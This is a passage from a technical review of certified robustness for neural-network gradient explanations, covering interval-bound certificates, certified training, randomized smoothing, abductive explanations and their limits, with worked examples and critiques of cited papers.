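The Adult task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the German Credit task is to predict whether someone has a good credit rating. Training ran for 100 epochs with α = 1. On Adult, the attack easily succeeded against networks trained normally or with the squared-gradient penalty, while most networks were harder to attack on German Credit. Only the gradient-certification loss produced certificates on either dataset. Simple linear models often do well on this kind of data, which may be why the penalty did not reduce accuracy.

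For MNIST, α was 0.5 and training ran for 35 epochs. The fully connected network had two hidden layers, each with 128 neurons according to the main text but 256 according to the appendix. The convolutional network had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, followed by a layer of 100 neurons. Both networks achieved high certified rates against the twenty corner targets described earlier.

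For the fully connected networks, the certificates held even for input boxes of half-width 1. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so such a box contains every possible image, and no image can have one of the target explanations. This guarantee is very strong, but it also means that the gradients for all ten digits lie in a single box that excludes those targets.

The medical tests used the same convolutional design and targets. DermaMNIST contains colour images of skin conditions, and BloodMNIST contains colour images of blood cells. Wicker and colleagues trained with ε_t and γ_t at 0.01 and tested with ε and γ at 0.025. Only their own loss gave nontrivial certified rates. On PneumoniaMNIST, the ordinary network resisted the attack well but received no certificates. Either the attack missed some vulnerability or the intervals were too loose, and the experiment does not show which.

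The appendix text attributes the 20% accuracy loss to BloodMNIST, but a figure caption attributes it to DermaMNIST. BloodMNIST is more likely, because the main paper gives the DermaMNIST loss as 5%. According to the same caption, certified robustness to input changes rose from 0% to 73%, which is probably also a BloodMNIST result. Wicker and colleagues think that better tuning could reduce the accuracy loss considerably.

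### Narrow ranges or small gradients?

A network can have narrow gradient ranges simply because its gradients are small. If we multiply the output weights of the worked example by 0.1, every score keeps its sign, so every yes-or-no answer stays the same. Each derivative and each width shrinks by a factor of 10, and each mean squared change by a factor of 100. A fixed threshold then becomes much easier to certify, although the explanation varies just as much relative to its size. The gradient-certification loss directly rewards shrinking the gradients in this way.

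Mehrpanah and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model became most robust only after its accuracy fell to chance. This can happen because a network that ignores its input has a gradient of zero, which is perfectly stable.

*Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* (Joo, Jeong and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same weakness in earlier penalties, which ignored the rescaling that people usually apply before comparing explanations. It combines a penalty on the distance between gradients with one on the angle between them. Shrinking the gradients reduces the distance without changing the angle. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, this method made explanations much more robust without significantly reducing accuracy, but it doesn't certify their robustness.

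Some of Wicker and colleagues' measures, such as the test on the financial datasets, also correct for scale, because multiplying all derivatives by the same number doesn't change which five are largest. The average widths of 10.199 and 0.026 aren't corrected for scale. If the gradients shrank by the same factor of about 400, the explanations would be no more stable in relative terms.

Their untargeted test on MNIST divides by the size of the original gradient v, but the main text and the caption differ on what is divided. In the text, the ratio is ‖c‖/‖v‖, where c is the vector in the computed box farthest from v, and the threshold is 2. This ratio can miss a complete reversal of the gradient's direction. In the worked example at half-width 0.4, v is (2, 2) and c is (−1, −1), so the ratio is 0.5 and the explanation passes easily. In the caption, the widths are divided by the gradient's size.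 If we take the norm of the widths, this gives 2 in the example, exactly at the threshold. The caption's version measures stability better, though a threshold of 2 is lenient for both.

The role of scale in the corner tests is unclear. A target has 25 ones among 784 pixels, so its mean squared distance from an all-zero gradient is 25/784, or about 0.032, which is below the 0.04 threshold for a successful attack. Taken literally, the test counts a blank explanation as a successful attack, so very small gradients would lower the certified rate instead of raising it. Wicker and colleagues may have rescaled the gradients first, but their description of the test does not mention this.

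Two results hint that gradients did shrink. The squared-gradient penalty, which directly penalizes gradient size, was the second-best method for obtaining certificates. The gradient-certification loss also made predictions certifiable, which narrow gradient ranges alone don't guarantee, since a steep linear function has gradient ranges of zero width but its prediction can still change within the box. Neither result is conclusive, because smaller weights also tighten the intervals. Reporting the average gradient size alongside the average range width would largely settle the question.

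### Can certified explanations reveal bias?

Wicker and colleagues also tested whether their training makes bias easier to see. In the two financial datasets, they gave a random fraction p of the majority group a positive label and the same fraction of the minority group a negative one. They then trained networks on these altered labels and measured the sensitive feature's share of the explanation,

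|vⱼ| / Σᵢ |vᵢ|,

where j is the sensitive feature. Dividing by the total removes the effect of scale. The share was much larger in networks trained with the gradient-certification loss, and they suggest that local linearity makes the explanations better calibrated.

Gender is usually coded as 0 or 1. If the score is linear between those values, changing only gender changes the score by exactly the derivative with respect to gender. If the score curves between them, the derivative at either value can be very different from the actual change.

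But the training methods produce different networks, which may not be equally biased. A nearly linear network could rely on gender more than a flexible one trained on the same labels, in which case the larger share would reflect a larger bias. To separate the two explanations, one could compare each network's share with the average change in its output when only gender changes.

Wicker and colleagues checked that the altered labels made the networks less fair. Differences in output between people who were identical except for their sensitive features grew with p on both datasets. A measure of unfairness between groups also grew on Adult, but the trend on German Credit was less clear. The study therefore shows that these explanations respond strongly to induced bias, but not that they measure it more accurately. Wicker and colleagues recommend the method only as a supplement to a full fairness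 evaluation.

### Certified training in 2025 and 2026

The clearest later use of certified gradient limits in training has a different aim: to stop a network from relying on irrelevant features. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) uses images in which a mask marks those features. Its loss penalises the largest gradient the masked features can have as they vary within a box. This maximum is estimated by random sampling, by adversarial search or, in the Cert-R4 version, by interval limits.

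One dataset, Decoy MNIST, adds a grey patch to a corner of each digit image. The patch's shade reveals the label during training but is unrelated to it during testing. Accuracy on the worst-performing group was 22% with ordinary training, 88% with the best earlier method and 95% with Cert-R4. On microscope images of plants, the corresponding figures were 53%, 76% and 82%.

The formula for Cert-R4 appears to contain a mistake. It measures how far the gradient can move from its original value, not how large it can become. A linear network that relies entirely on the grey patch would incur no penalty, because its gradient never changes. The correct bound for each masked feature is the larger of the absolute values of the gradient's two limits.

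Ghitu and colleagues also report the average width of the computed limits for masked features. To correct for scale, they give the ratio of this width to the average width for the remaining features.

| Dataset | Width, ordinary training | Width, Cert-R4 | Ratio, ordinary training | Ratio, Cert-R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 500 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 0.02 |
| Decoy DERM (skin images with added patches) | 6,700 | 1.3 | 0.85 | 0.003 |
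| ISIC (skin lesions) | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Plant | 4,000 | 89 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

On the two datasets with artificial patches, Cert-R4 narrowed the limits for the masked features far more than for the others, as intended. On the plant images, the widths fell by a factor of about 45 but the ratio hardly changed, so the limits for the useful features narrowed about as much. On ISIC, the network trained with a simple gradient penalty would look best by width alone (0.0017), but Ghitu and colleagues note that it was insensitive to every feature and learned poorly.

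Their results also suggest that the number of weights is not the main obstacle to certified gradient training. One layer of the plant network has about 177 million weights, but the network has only four convolutional layers. They report only the sampling and search versions for ResNet-18 and the language model BERT, which are much deeper.

Certified training for predictions has developed further. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) first trains a teacher network on adversarial examples, then trains a second network to match the teacher's outputs on attacked images. A small interval penalty keeps the second network certifiable. Each pair of figures below gives the accuracy on clean images, then the share of images with a correct and certified prediction.

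| Images and half-width | Plain interval training | Melis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.5% / 93.8% | 98.9% / 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.5% / 56.0% | 79.2% / 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.5% / 35.3% | 53.7% / 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.8% / 19.8% | 40.1% / 28.2% |

Progress has been large for small boxes but slight for larger ones. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned each of several earlier methods across the full range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. They found that recent advances were much smaller than published comparisons had suggested, especially for larger boxes.

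On MNIST, training a network for certified predictions lowers its accuracy much less than training it for certified explanations. With plain interval training at half-width 0.3, a network classifies 98.5% of clean digits correctly, whereas Wicker and colleagues lost about 2 percentage points of accuracy for every 0.01 of training half-width. The networks differ, but a gap this large probably reflects the task, since a constant gradient requires a linear score and a constant prediction doesn't.

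The newer methods succeed partly because they no longer require a sound bound during training. They combine a lower bound on the worst-case loss, found by adversarial search, with an upper bound computed using intervals, and then certify the trained network with a sound and complete verifier. According to Melis and colleagues, training with tighter relaxations generally works worse than training with intervals, perhaps because tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and harder to minimise.

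The final verification can be slow. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), Konstantin Kaulen describes 60,000 verification tasks on networks produced by certified training. The verifier did not finish 2,994 of them within 1,000 seconds each.

Gradient-range certificates could use the same approach. Training would combine the largest gradient change that an attack finds with a small penalty on the interval widths, and branch and bound would then certify the trained network. Ghitu and colleagues have tried both training terms, but as alternatives, and they suggest tighter linear bounds as future work. No published method seems to combine the two terms for explanations. Such a method would still have to handle the jumps in a ReLU network's gradient limits, and its results would need a measure that corrects for gradient size.

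## What other guarantees can be given for an explanation?

Computed bounds on a gradient get looser as a network gets deeper, so certificates based on these bounds have mostly covered small networks. Researchers have obtained different guarantees for larger networks. Some average the explanation over random noise, which makes it change more slowly with the input. Others don't use gradients and instead prove that certain features are enough to determine the prediction.

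### Averaging over random noise

SmoothGrad (2017) averages the saliency maps of many copies of an input, each with random noise added. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) proves that a modified version of this average keeps a minimum number of its top features when the input moves a short distance.

The worked example shows why averaging helps. Near (1, 0.1), the derivative with respect to x₂ jumps from 0 to 2 when x₂ becomes positive. If the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.1, a noisy copy of the input has a positive x₂ with probability Φ(x₂/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The averaged derivative is therefore about 2Φ(x₂/σ), which is 1.008 at x₂ = 0.001 and 0.992 at x₂ = −0.001. The averaged explanation is far more stable, but it isn't the network's gradient at either input.

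The proof covers any score h between 0 and 1. Let h̄(x) be the average of h over noisy copies of x. Moving the input a Euclidean distance of at most ρ changes Φ⁻¹(h̄) by at most ρ/σ. The worst case is a score that jumps from 0 to 1 across a flat boundary, as the slope s₁ does at x₂ = 0. The network's weights don't appear in this bound, so depth doesn't loosen it.

The scores of two features can approach each other by ρ/σ each. Feature i therefore stays ahead of feature j if

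Φ⁻¹(h̄ᵢ) − Φ⁻¹(h̄ⱼ) ≥ 2ρ/σ.

For scores of 0.9 and 0.4, the left side is 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53, so the order is safe for any ρ up to about 0.77σ.

To certify that at least i of the top K features stay in the top K, it is enough that the i-th highest score stays ahead of the one originally ranked 2K − i + 1. If fewer than i stayed, at least K − i + 1 new features would have entered the top K. All of them started below rank K, so at least one started at rank 2K − i + 1 or lower. The original top i features stay ahead of that one, so they would be in the top K too, which contradicts the assumption that fewer than i stayed. The printed theorem uses rank 2K − i instead. This is sound but stricter than necessary, and when i = K it compares a score with itself, so it can never certify that the whole top K stays.

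Levine and colleagues had to modify SmoothGrad to get useful certificates from the theorem. They first took the absolute value of each gradient and divided by the largest, so that every score lay between 0 and 1, but the certificates were vacuous. They then set a fixed fraction of the values in each noisy map (the largest ones) to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging. A pixel's averaged score is then the share of noisy copies in which it ranks near the top. The first version's vacuous certificates seem to have been caused by a few extreme values, which squeeze all the other scores towards zero. A milder version that kept intermediate values but clipped the top 1% did almost as well, but it was nearly useless without the clipping.

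The guarantee holds only with high probability because nobody can compute the exact average. Software has to estimate it from q noisy copies. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least p, all n estimated scores lie within

c = √(ln(2n/(1 − p)) / (2q))

of their true values. An ImageNet photograph has n = 150,528 values. With p = 0.95 and the 50 copies that SmoothGrad's inventors suggested, c is 0.395, so one feature would need a lead of at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which lowers c to 0.031. An unlucky set of copies can still produce a false certificate, and drawing more makes this less likely without ruling it out.

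The guarantee also compares the map estimated at the original input with the exact average at the perturbed input. A user who explains the perturbed input gets another estimate, which has its own sampling error.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*, extend the approach beyond Euclidean distance, so their certificates can also cover a box of inputs. They replace each value in a noisy map with a fixed score for its rank, draw the noise from a wider family of distributions, and use Rényi differential privacy to bound how much the average of these scores can change. In tests, they found their maps about 10% more robust than the earlier ones.

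### Certifying individual pixels

A guaranteed overlap of 60% doesn't tell a user which pixels make up the 60%. Anani and colleagues certify each pixel separately, for any method that produces an attribution map (a map of importance scores):

1. Add noise to the image n times and compute the map for each copy.
2. In each map, label the top K% of pixels 1 and the rest 0.
3. Certify a pixel's label if a statistical test shows that its probability under the noise exceeds a threshold τ. Otherwise, abstain.

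The certified radius is R = σΦ⁻¹(τ). Moving the input by less than R lowers Φ⁻¹ of the label's probability by less than Φ⁻¹(τ), so the probability stays above one half and the majority label cannot change. The paper's theorem is slightly too strong in stating that the certified label stays the same. A pixel whose probability starts just above τ can drop below it within the radius, and the method would then abstain.

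They tested 12 attribution methods on 100 ImageNet images and five classifiers: ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-50-2, ResNet-152, VGG-11 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Each map used 100 noisy copies of the image, and the confidence level was 99.9%. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, the radius was 0.10. More noise increased it to 0.17 and 0.22, but most methods then had fewer certified pixels.

On ResNet-18, close to 0% of pixels were certified for plain input gradients, and most other methods that work back from the output to the pixels did equally badly. Layer-wise relevance propagation was the exception, second only to RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the score changes. RISE needs 6,000 masked images for each map, so certifying one image takes about 600,000 runs of the network.

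An explanation can have a high certified share and still be poor. When Anani and colleagues computed gradients at the network's last spatial layer instead of at the pixels, nearly everything was certifiable, but the maps were an almost constant grid that did no better than chance at locating the right object. The certified share also depends on K. If a method ranked pixels at random, each pixel would fall outside the top 5% in 95% of copies, so the test with K = 5 would certify nearly every pixel as unimportant, while with K = 50 it would certify almost none.

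The number of copies also limits the radius. At τ = 0.95, the certified share fell to zero for every method because 100 copies are too few to certify anything at that level. A label with a probability of exactly 0.95 would appear in all 100 copies about 0.6% of the time, which is more than the permitted error of 0.1%.

### Smoothed maps or the network's own gradient?

| | Wicker and colleagues | Levine and colleagues | Anani and colleagues |
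|---|---|---|---|
| What stays stable | The network's own gradient | Top features of an averaged map | Each pixel's majority label under noise |
| Perturbation set | Box | Euclidean ball | Euclidean ball |
| Strength | Proof | Chosen probability, such as 95% | 99.9% confidence |
| Computation | About four forward passes | 8,192 gradients | 100 attribution maps |
| Networks | Up to two convolutional layers and a fully connected one | ResNet-50 | Up to ResNet-152 and ViT-B/16 |

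Smoothing scales better because it only requires running the network, whereas interval limits must be computed for every neuron. But a user who wants the guarantee has to accept the averaged map as the explanation and run the network on noisy copies of the input each time. This may suit a doctor who needs a steady picture. It is less informative for an auditor who wants to know whether the network behaves erratically near an input, because averaging hides abrupt changes.

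The radii are hard to compare because some describe balls and others describe boxes. In n dimensions, a box's corners lie √n times its half-width from the centre, so the ball of radius 0.03 that Levine and colleagues used on ImageNet only has room for a box with a half-width of about one-fiftieth of a grey level. Wicker and colleagues' boxes on MNIST allow every pixel to change by about three grey levels at once. But the ball allows a single value to change by seven grey levels if the others stay fixed, which is more than those boxes allow.

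Levine and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola for ReLU networks. It computes the radius of a Euclidean ball around the input within which no neuron switches on or off, so the gradient is exactly constant. At (1, 0.1) in the worked example, the largest such radius is 0.1, the distance to the crease at x₂ = 0. The method gives no guarantee beyond the first crease, while a gradient range can still limit how much the gradient changes there.

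### Features that are enough to fix the prediction

An abductive explanation is a set of features whose original values guarantee the predicted class, however the other features change within the perturbation set. The set of all features always qualifies, so the useful sets are small ones. A set is minimal if removing any one feature breaks the guarantee. A minimal set may not be the smallest possible, because a different set with fewer features may also guarantee the prediction.

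This property differs from gradient stability. In the worked example at half-width 0.4, the score is ReLU(2x₂) + 2x₁ − 1, which equals 1.2 at the original input (1, 0.1). Suppose the answer is "yes" when the score exceeds a threshold.

| Threshold for "yes" | Smallest abductive explanation | Gradient ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No features | [2, 2] and [0, 2] |
| 0.9 | x₁ | [2, 2] and [0, 2] |
| 1.1 | x₁ and x₂ | [2, 2] and [0, 2] |

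With a threshold of 0, every input in the box gets a "yes", so no feature needs fixing, even though the derivative with respect to x₂ is unstable. With a threshold of 0.9, fixing x₁ at 1 keeps the score at 1 or more, so x₂ provably cannot change the answer. The abductive explanation therefore depends on the threshold, while the gradient is (2, 2) in both cases and ranks the two features equally.

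Stability doesn't imply a small set of fixed features either. The gradient is (2, 2) throughout the box of half-width 0.08. But if the threshold is 1.1, lowering either feature by 0.08 brings the score to 1.04, so both must be fixed.

The basic algorithm starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them one at a time. It uses a verifier to check whether the prediction can change when a feature varies along with those already freed. The feature stays free if the verifier proves that the prediction can't change, and goes into the explanation if the verifier finds a counterexample. On large networks the verifier often runs out of time, and the feature has to go into the explanation without any evidence that it matters.

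De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, separate these undecided features from the ones with counterexamples. Their program, FaVeX, also lets the undecided features vary in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find. It tests features in batches at first and starts each search for a counterexample from the result of the previous one.

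They presented the work at ECOOP, a programming conference, in 2026. Their largest network has about 230,000 ReLUs and 17 million weights, and was trained to make its predictions certifiable. On MNIST with a half-width of 0.25, computing an explanation under the standard definition took almost four hours per image. The explanation contained 452 of the 784 pixels, and no counterexample was found for any of them. Under the new definition, the computation took 74 minutes and the explanation contained 457 pixels, 207 of them with counterexamples. These averages cover only three images, and an explanation that includes more than half the image isn't very informative. For a network with 20 ReLUs and a half-width of 0.1, the explanation had 71 pixels and took 21 seconds to compute.

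A counterexample under the new definition is weaker evidence that a feature matters than one under the standard definition, because the undecided features vary too. In De Palma and colleagues' nine-feature example, the new method finds a counterexample for a feature that the standard method proves can safely vary.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses linear bounds to free many features at once. Each rival class's lead over the predicted class has a linear upper bound W·x′ + b, and letting feature j vary by up to ε raises this bound by at most ε|Wⱼ|. A set of features can therefore be freed together if, for every rival class, the bound at the original input plus the sum of these increases is at most zero. FAME chooses the set greedily, recomputes tighter bounds for the features that remain, and repeats.

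To tighten the bounds, FAME assumes at most m additional features vary. The printed algorithm checks the set's size before adding a feature, so it could free m + 1 features using bounds proved only for m. Unless the released code avoids this, the result may be unsound.

On a small residual network for CIFAR-10, with a half-width of 2/255, one pass freed an average of only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated passes freed 476 in about 32 minutes, while exact methods timed out or ran out of memory. The paper reports a lower average, 241 freed pixels, for the full procedure, which is puzzling because the procedure's extra step can only free more. The two averages may cover different images. The sets are minimal only with respect to the linear bounds, so a more precise verifier might free more pixels.

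Stability is a guarantee that takes less computation. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023) calls a selection of features stable if revealing hidden features does not change its explanatory power, and proves relaxed versions of this property by smoothing the classifier over random masks. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) object that such certificates need heavy smoothing and are often too conservative. They propose soft stability, a probabilistic guarantee based on random sampling that works with any classifier and any attribution method. They also found that mild smoothing gave a better balance between accuracy and stability.

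## What does a certificate leave unproved?

### No certificate and no attack

A failed certificate does not show whether the explanation is unstable or the bounds are too loose. An attack can sometimes show that the explanation is unstable by finding a counterexample. α,β-CROWN, the verification program that Li and colleagues describe, first searches for a counterexample, then bounds the quantity over the whole box, and then splits the box until it finds a proof or a counterexample or runs out of time. It returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

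Explanations could have the same three verdicts. In the worked example at half-width 0.4, moving x₂ from 0.1 to −0.1 changes the gradient by a mean squared error of 2, and the interval limits prove that no change exceeds 9. An attacker who needs a change of 2 or less can therefore succeed, one who needs more than 9 can't, and the answer for anything in between is unknown. Linear bounds lower the limit from 9 to 2, which closes the gap. Publishing both the change found and the proven limit would show how far apart they are. This information is missing for the chest X-ray network that resisted attacks well but received no certificates.

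For ordinarily trained networks the gap is usually large, because widths multiply from layer to layer. Let B be the largest total of absolute weights leaving any one neuron or input feature, G the largest absolute output weight, and d the width of the slope intervals, which lie between 0 and 1. In each backward step, the slopes add at most d times the gradient's size to its width, and the weights then multiply both the size and the width by at most B. After K hidden layers,

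width ≤ K · d · G · Bᴷ.

With B = 5, the formula allows a width of 50dG for two hidden layers and about 94,000dG for six. The formula is pessimistic, since in the worked example, where B = 2, it gives a width of 8 when the actual interval is 4 wide. But ordinary training does nothing to keep B small. The forward run adds to the problem because its intervals also widen with depth, leaving more neurons uncertain in later layers.

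Gründler and colleagues use a matrix version of this rule in their convergence proofs:

width(XY) ≤ ‖X‖ · width(Y) + ‖Y‖ · width(X),

where ‖·‖ is the largest row sum of absolute values. As printed, it is false. If X is the row ([0, 1], [0, 1]) and Y is a column of two ones, the product is [0, 2], but the formula allows a width of only 1. The last term needs the largest column sum of Y instead. The convergence results should survive the correction, because they only need some finite constant.

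### Jumps and curvature

Tighter bounds can't help when the derivative's true range is wide. At (1, 0) in the worked example, the derivative with respect to x₂ ranges from 0 to 2 in every box around the input, however small. Splitting the box doesn't help, because some piece always touches the crease. This is why Gründler and colleagues assume a differentiable activation function when they guarantee that derivative bounds tighten as boxes shrink.

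They offer a different test for ReLU networks. The inputs that share the same pattern of on and off neurons form a convex set, so if all the corners of a box have the same pattern, the whole box does too, and the gradient is constant there. In a box of half-width 0.08 around (1, 0.1), every neuron is on at all four corners, which proves that the gradient is (2, 2) throughout the box. Intervals could prove this only for half-widths below 0.05. They call the test efficient, which is true in two dimensions, but a box around a 784-pixel image has about 10²³⁶ corners to check.

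A smooth activation function removes the jump. Suppose we replace the ReLU in the first neuron of layer 2 with softplus, log(1 + e^(βu))/β, whose slope is 1/(1 + e^(−βu)). A larger β makes it more like a ReLU. Around (1, 0), the true range for x₂ becomes:

| Half-width | ReLU | Softplus, β = 10 | Softplus, β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | [0, 2] | [0.24, 1.76] | [0.00, 2.00] |
| 0.01 | [0, 2] | [0.90, 1.10] | [0.24, 1.76] |
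| 0.001 | [0, 2] | [0.99, 1.01] | [0.90, 1.10] |

The range now shrinks with the box, but its width is still about 2βε for small boxes. The jump has become a region of high curvature, and with β = 100 the range for a box of half-width 0.1 is about as wide as before. A smaller β reduces the curvature but changes the score, by 0.07 at the crease when β = 10. The certificate also covers only the softplus network, so anyone who relies on it has to deploy that network instead of the original.

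Kinks may matter less in wide networks than in this tiny one. The gradient's jump at a kink is proportional to the weights on the paths through the neuron that switches. If thousands of neurons each contribute a little, the gradient can change gradually through many small jumps, and its range can still be narrow over a box that crosses many kinks.

### Which box, and which threshold?

Every certificate depends on a half-width ε, and those for the attack tests also depend on a threshold τ. Wicker and colleagues set their thresholds by visual inspection, which is hard for others to check.

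The half-width is easier to justify when the variation has a physical cause. One benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* moves the camera slightly in indoor scenes and bounds each pixel by the lowest and highest values it reaches. Each pixel therefore has its own half-width, determined by the camera movement. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. Another benchmark places an image generator in front of a digit classifier and varies the generator's few inputs to shear the digit, so the perturbation set contains only images that the generator can produce. A gradient certificate could use the same arrangement by starting the forward run at the generator's inputs and stopping the backward run at the pixels.

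Measurements of ordinary noise can't justify a choice of ε against an attacker, who needn't stay within that noise. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) note in *Position*, a paper on the gap between certified robustness and security, that limits on perturbation size are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. Moving a photograph one pixel to the left can change many pixel values a lot, even though the picture looks the same.

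The threshold can often be avoided altogether. A user rarely cares about a mean squared error of 2 as such. In the worked example it corresponds to x₂ losing all its importance, so a certificate at τ = 3 permits exactly the change that a user would most want to rule out. It seems better to start from a conclusion that someone would draw from the explanation and find the largest box in which it holds:

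- The derivative with respect to x₁ is positive at every half-width below 0.5.
- The derivative with respect to x₂ is positive at every half-width below 0.1.

A lender who knows that x₂ is accurate only to within 0.2 can tell which of these to rely on. Repeating the certification at different half-widths produces such figures, though loose bounds will make them too small.

### Stable explanations that mislead

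An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the network uses its input. Stability is a different property, though within the box the two are related. Let g be the gradient at the original input x, and use it to predict the score at another input x′ in the box. Integrating the gradient along the line between them shows that the error is at most

|f(x′) − f(x) − g·(x′ − x)| ≤ ε Σᵢ δᵢ,

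where δᵢ is the width of feature i's range. Narrow ranges therefore prove that the gradient predicts the effect of every change inside the box, including changes to several features at once. In the worked example at half-width 0.4, the bound is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and the largest error is 0.6, at x₂ = −0.3. This is a real guarantee of faithfulness, and a more useful one than stability alone.

A certificate proves nothing about inputs outside its box. At (1, −0.1) the gradient is (2, 0), and it is constant in a box of half-width 0.09, so the certificate is as strong as possible. But raising x₂ to 0.9 raises the score from 1.0 to 2.8. A person who read the certified explanation as "x₂ doesn't matter" would be badly wrong. Most questions people ask about a decision concern changes of this size. An applicant, for example, wants to know what would happen if their income were substantially higher.

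Some explanation methods fail much more basic checks. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and, separately, trained networks on random labels. If a saliency map barely changes, it can't be describing what the network learned. Plain gradients passed these tests, but guided backpropagation, which alters the backward pass to produce cleaner pictures, failed. They also warned that judging maps by eye can mislead, because a map's resemblance to an object's outline may come from the image rather than the network.

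An explanation that fails such a check can still be certified, and one that passes can have a useless certificate. A network with small random weights also has narrow gradient ranges, so certification can't distinguish it from a trained one. A map that copied the edges in the image would also be fairly stable but would contain no information about the network. In a later study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations could reveal when a network relied on image backgrounds but could not conclusively identify mislabelled training examples. People asked to spot defective models relied mostly on the models' predictions instead of the explanations.

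The evidence that certified training makes explanations more faithful is weak. Wicker and colleagues found that the maps became sparser and seemed to agree better with intuitively important parts of the image. They showed the first test image of each dataset to avoid picking favourable ones, but they still judged the maps by eye, which is the practice Adebayo and colleagues warned about. The bias experiment by Wicker and colleagues is stronger evidence because there is a known cause to detect, but it can't distinguish a more accurate explanation from a more biased network.

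### What carries over to predictions and other explanations

Bounds on the gradient also limit how much the prediction can change, because the score changes by at most ε times the largest l1 norm of the gradient in the box. That norm is at most Σᵢ Mᵢ, where Mᵢ is again the larger absolute value of the two bounds for feature i. Gründler and colleagues use the same fact to get a certified local Lipschitz constant from their derivative bounds.

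In the worked example at half-width 0.4, the exact ranges give a largest change of 0.4 × (2 + 2) = 1.6, so the score lies between −0.4 and 2.8. The upper end is exact. The score does stay positive, but the lower end is too low to prove it. Passing intervals forwards gave a range of 0 to 4.4. Both ranges are sound, so the score must lie between 0 and 2.8. With more than two classes, we must bound the gradient of the difference between the predicted class's score and each rival's. The label can't change if every difference exceeds ε times the bound on its gradient's norm.

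**Gradient times input** multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature. Both factors can vary over the box, so the limits on a feature's score are the smallest and largest of the four products of their endpoints. In the example, x₁ runs from 0.6 to 1.4 and its derivative is 2, so its score lies in [1.2, 2.8]. For x₂, multiplying [−0.3, 0.5] by [0, 2] gives [−0.6, 1.0]. The true range is [0, 1.0], because the derivative is 0 whenever x₂ is negative. Splitting the box at the crease recovers this range. The explanation varies with the input even when the gradient is constant, so a linear model isn't perfectly stable by this measure.

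**Integrated gradients** averages the gradient along the line from a baseline b, often a black image, to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + t(x − b)) dt.

If bounds on the gradient hold along the whole line from the baseline to the input, they also hold for the average gradient on that line and therefore bound IGᵢ. But a small box around the input doesn't contain the baseline. If the baseline in the example is b = (0, 0), the derivative with respect to x₁ is 0 for the first half of the line to (1, 0.1) and 2 for the second half, so IG₁ is 1. The certified derivative near (1, 0.1) is exactly 2, and multiplying it by x₁ = 1 would give twice the correct value.

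Enlarging the box until it contains the baseline usually makes the limits useless. A chain of boxes would be better, although each extra box needs another certification. If x varies by ε, the point at position t on the line varies by only tε, so a fairly small box can cover each short stretch of the line. One can then bound the gradient in each box and average the limits, weighting them by the length of each stretch. For the example at half-width 0.05, IG₁ equals 2x₁ − 1, so its true range is only [0.9, 1.1].

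The limits for a box of half-width ε + r also apply to **SmoothGrad** if its noise never exceeds r in any feature. The usual Gaussian noise has no maximum. With 784 pixels, the chance that every pixel's noise stays within three standard deviations is only about 12%, and the chance that it stays within five is 99.96%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the standard deviation is 0.1, five standard deviations would make r 0.5, which is half the full range. Cutting off the noise at a smaller value would make the guarantee simple but change the explanation slightly. The smoothing certificates avoid the problem by working with the noise distribution directly.

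### Pooling, normalisation and large networks

The method Wicker and colleagues published in 2022 excluded pooling and batch normalisation, and they could not scale it to VGG16. Scale is now a larger obstacle than the excluded layers. Max-pooling can be rewritten with ReLUs as max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), so its derivatives with respect to a and b are s and 1 − s, where s is the slope of ReLU(a − b). If a pixel feeds both a and b with weight 1, the derivative with respect to that pixel is exactly 1, but interval arithmetic bounds s and 1 − s separately and gives [0, 2]. Linear bounds keep track of s in both terms, so it cancels.

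Layer normalisation, common in transformers, is harder to bound than batch normalisation because it divides by the spread of the current values. This divisor depends on the input, which adds more products to the backward pass.

Verification programs can now bound the outputs of most common network designs. Li and colleagues list convolutions, maxima, matrix products and softmax among the operators that α,β-CROWN supports, but the list doesn't show which of these also have the gradient nodes that the program needs to bound derivatives. The published evidence for gradients covers only fully connected and convolutional layers, ReLUs, smooth activations and max-pooling, on networks with at most a handful of convolutional layers.

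The 2026 competition shows how far certifying outputs is ahead of certifying gradients. One benchmark uses VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, with perturbations ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. Another uses two vision transformers, but these have only two or three layers, three attention heads, and batch normalisation in place of layer normalisation. Both benchmarks test whether the predicted class can change. Even if a tool can load a network as large as VGG16, it may not produce useful limits, and by the formula for compounding widths, the limits on the network's gradient could be extremely wide.

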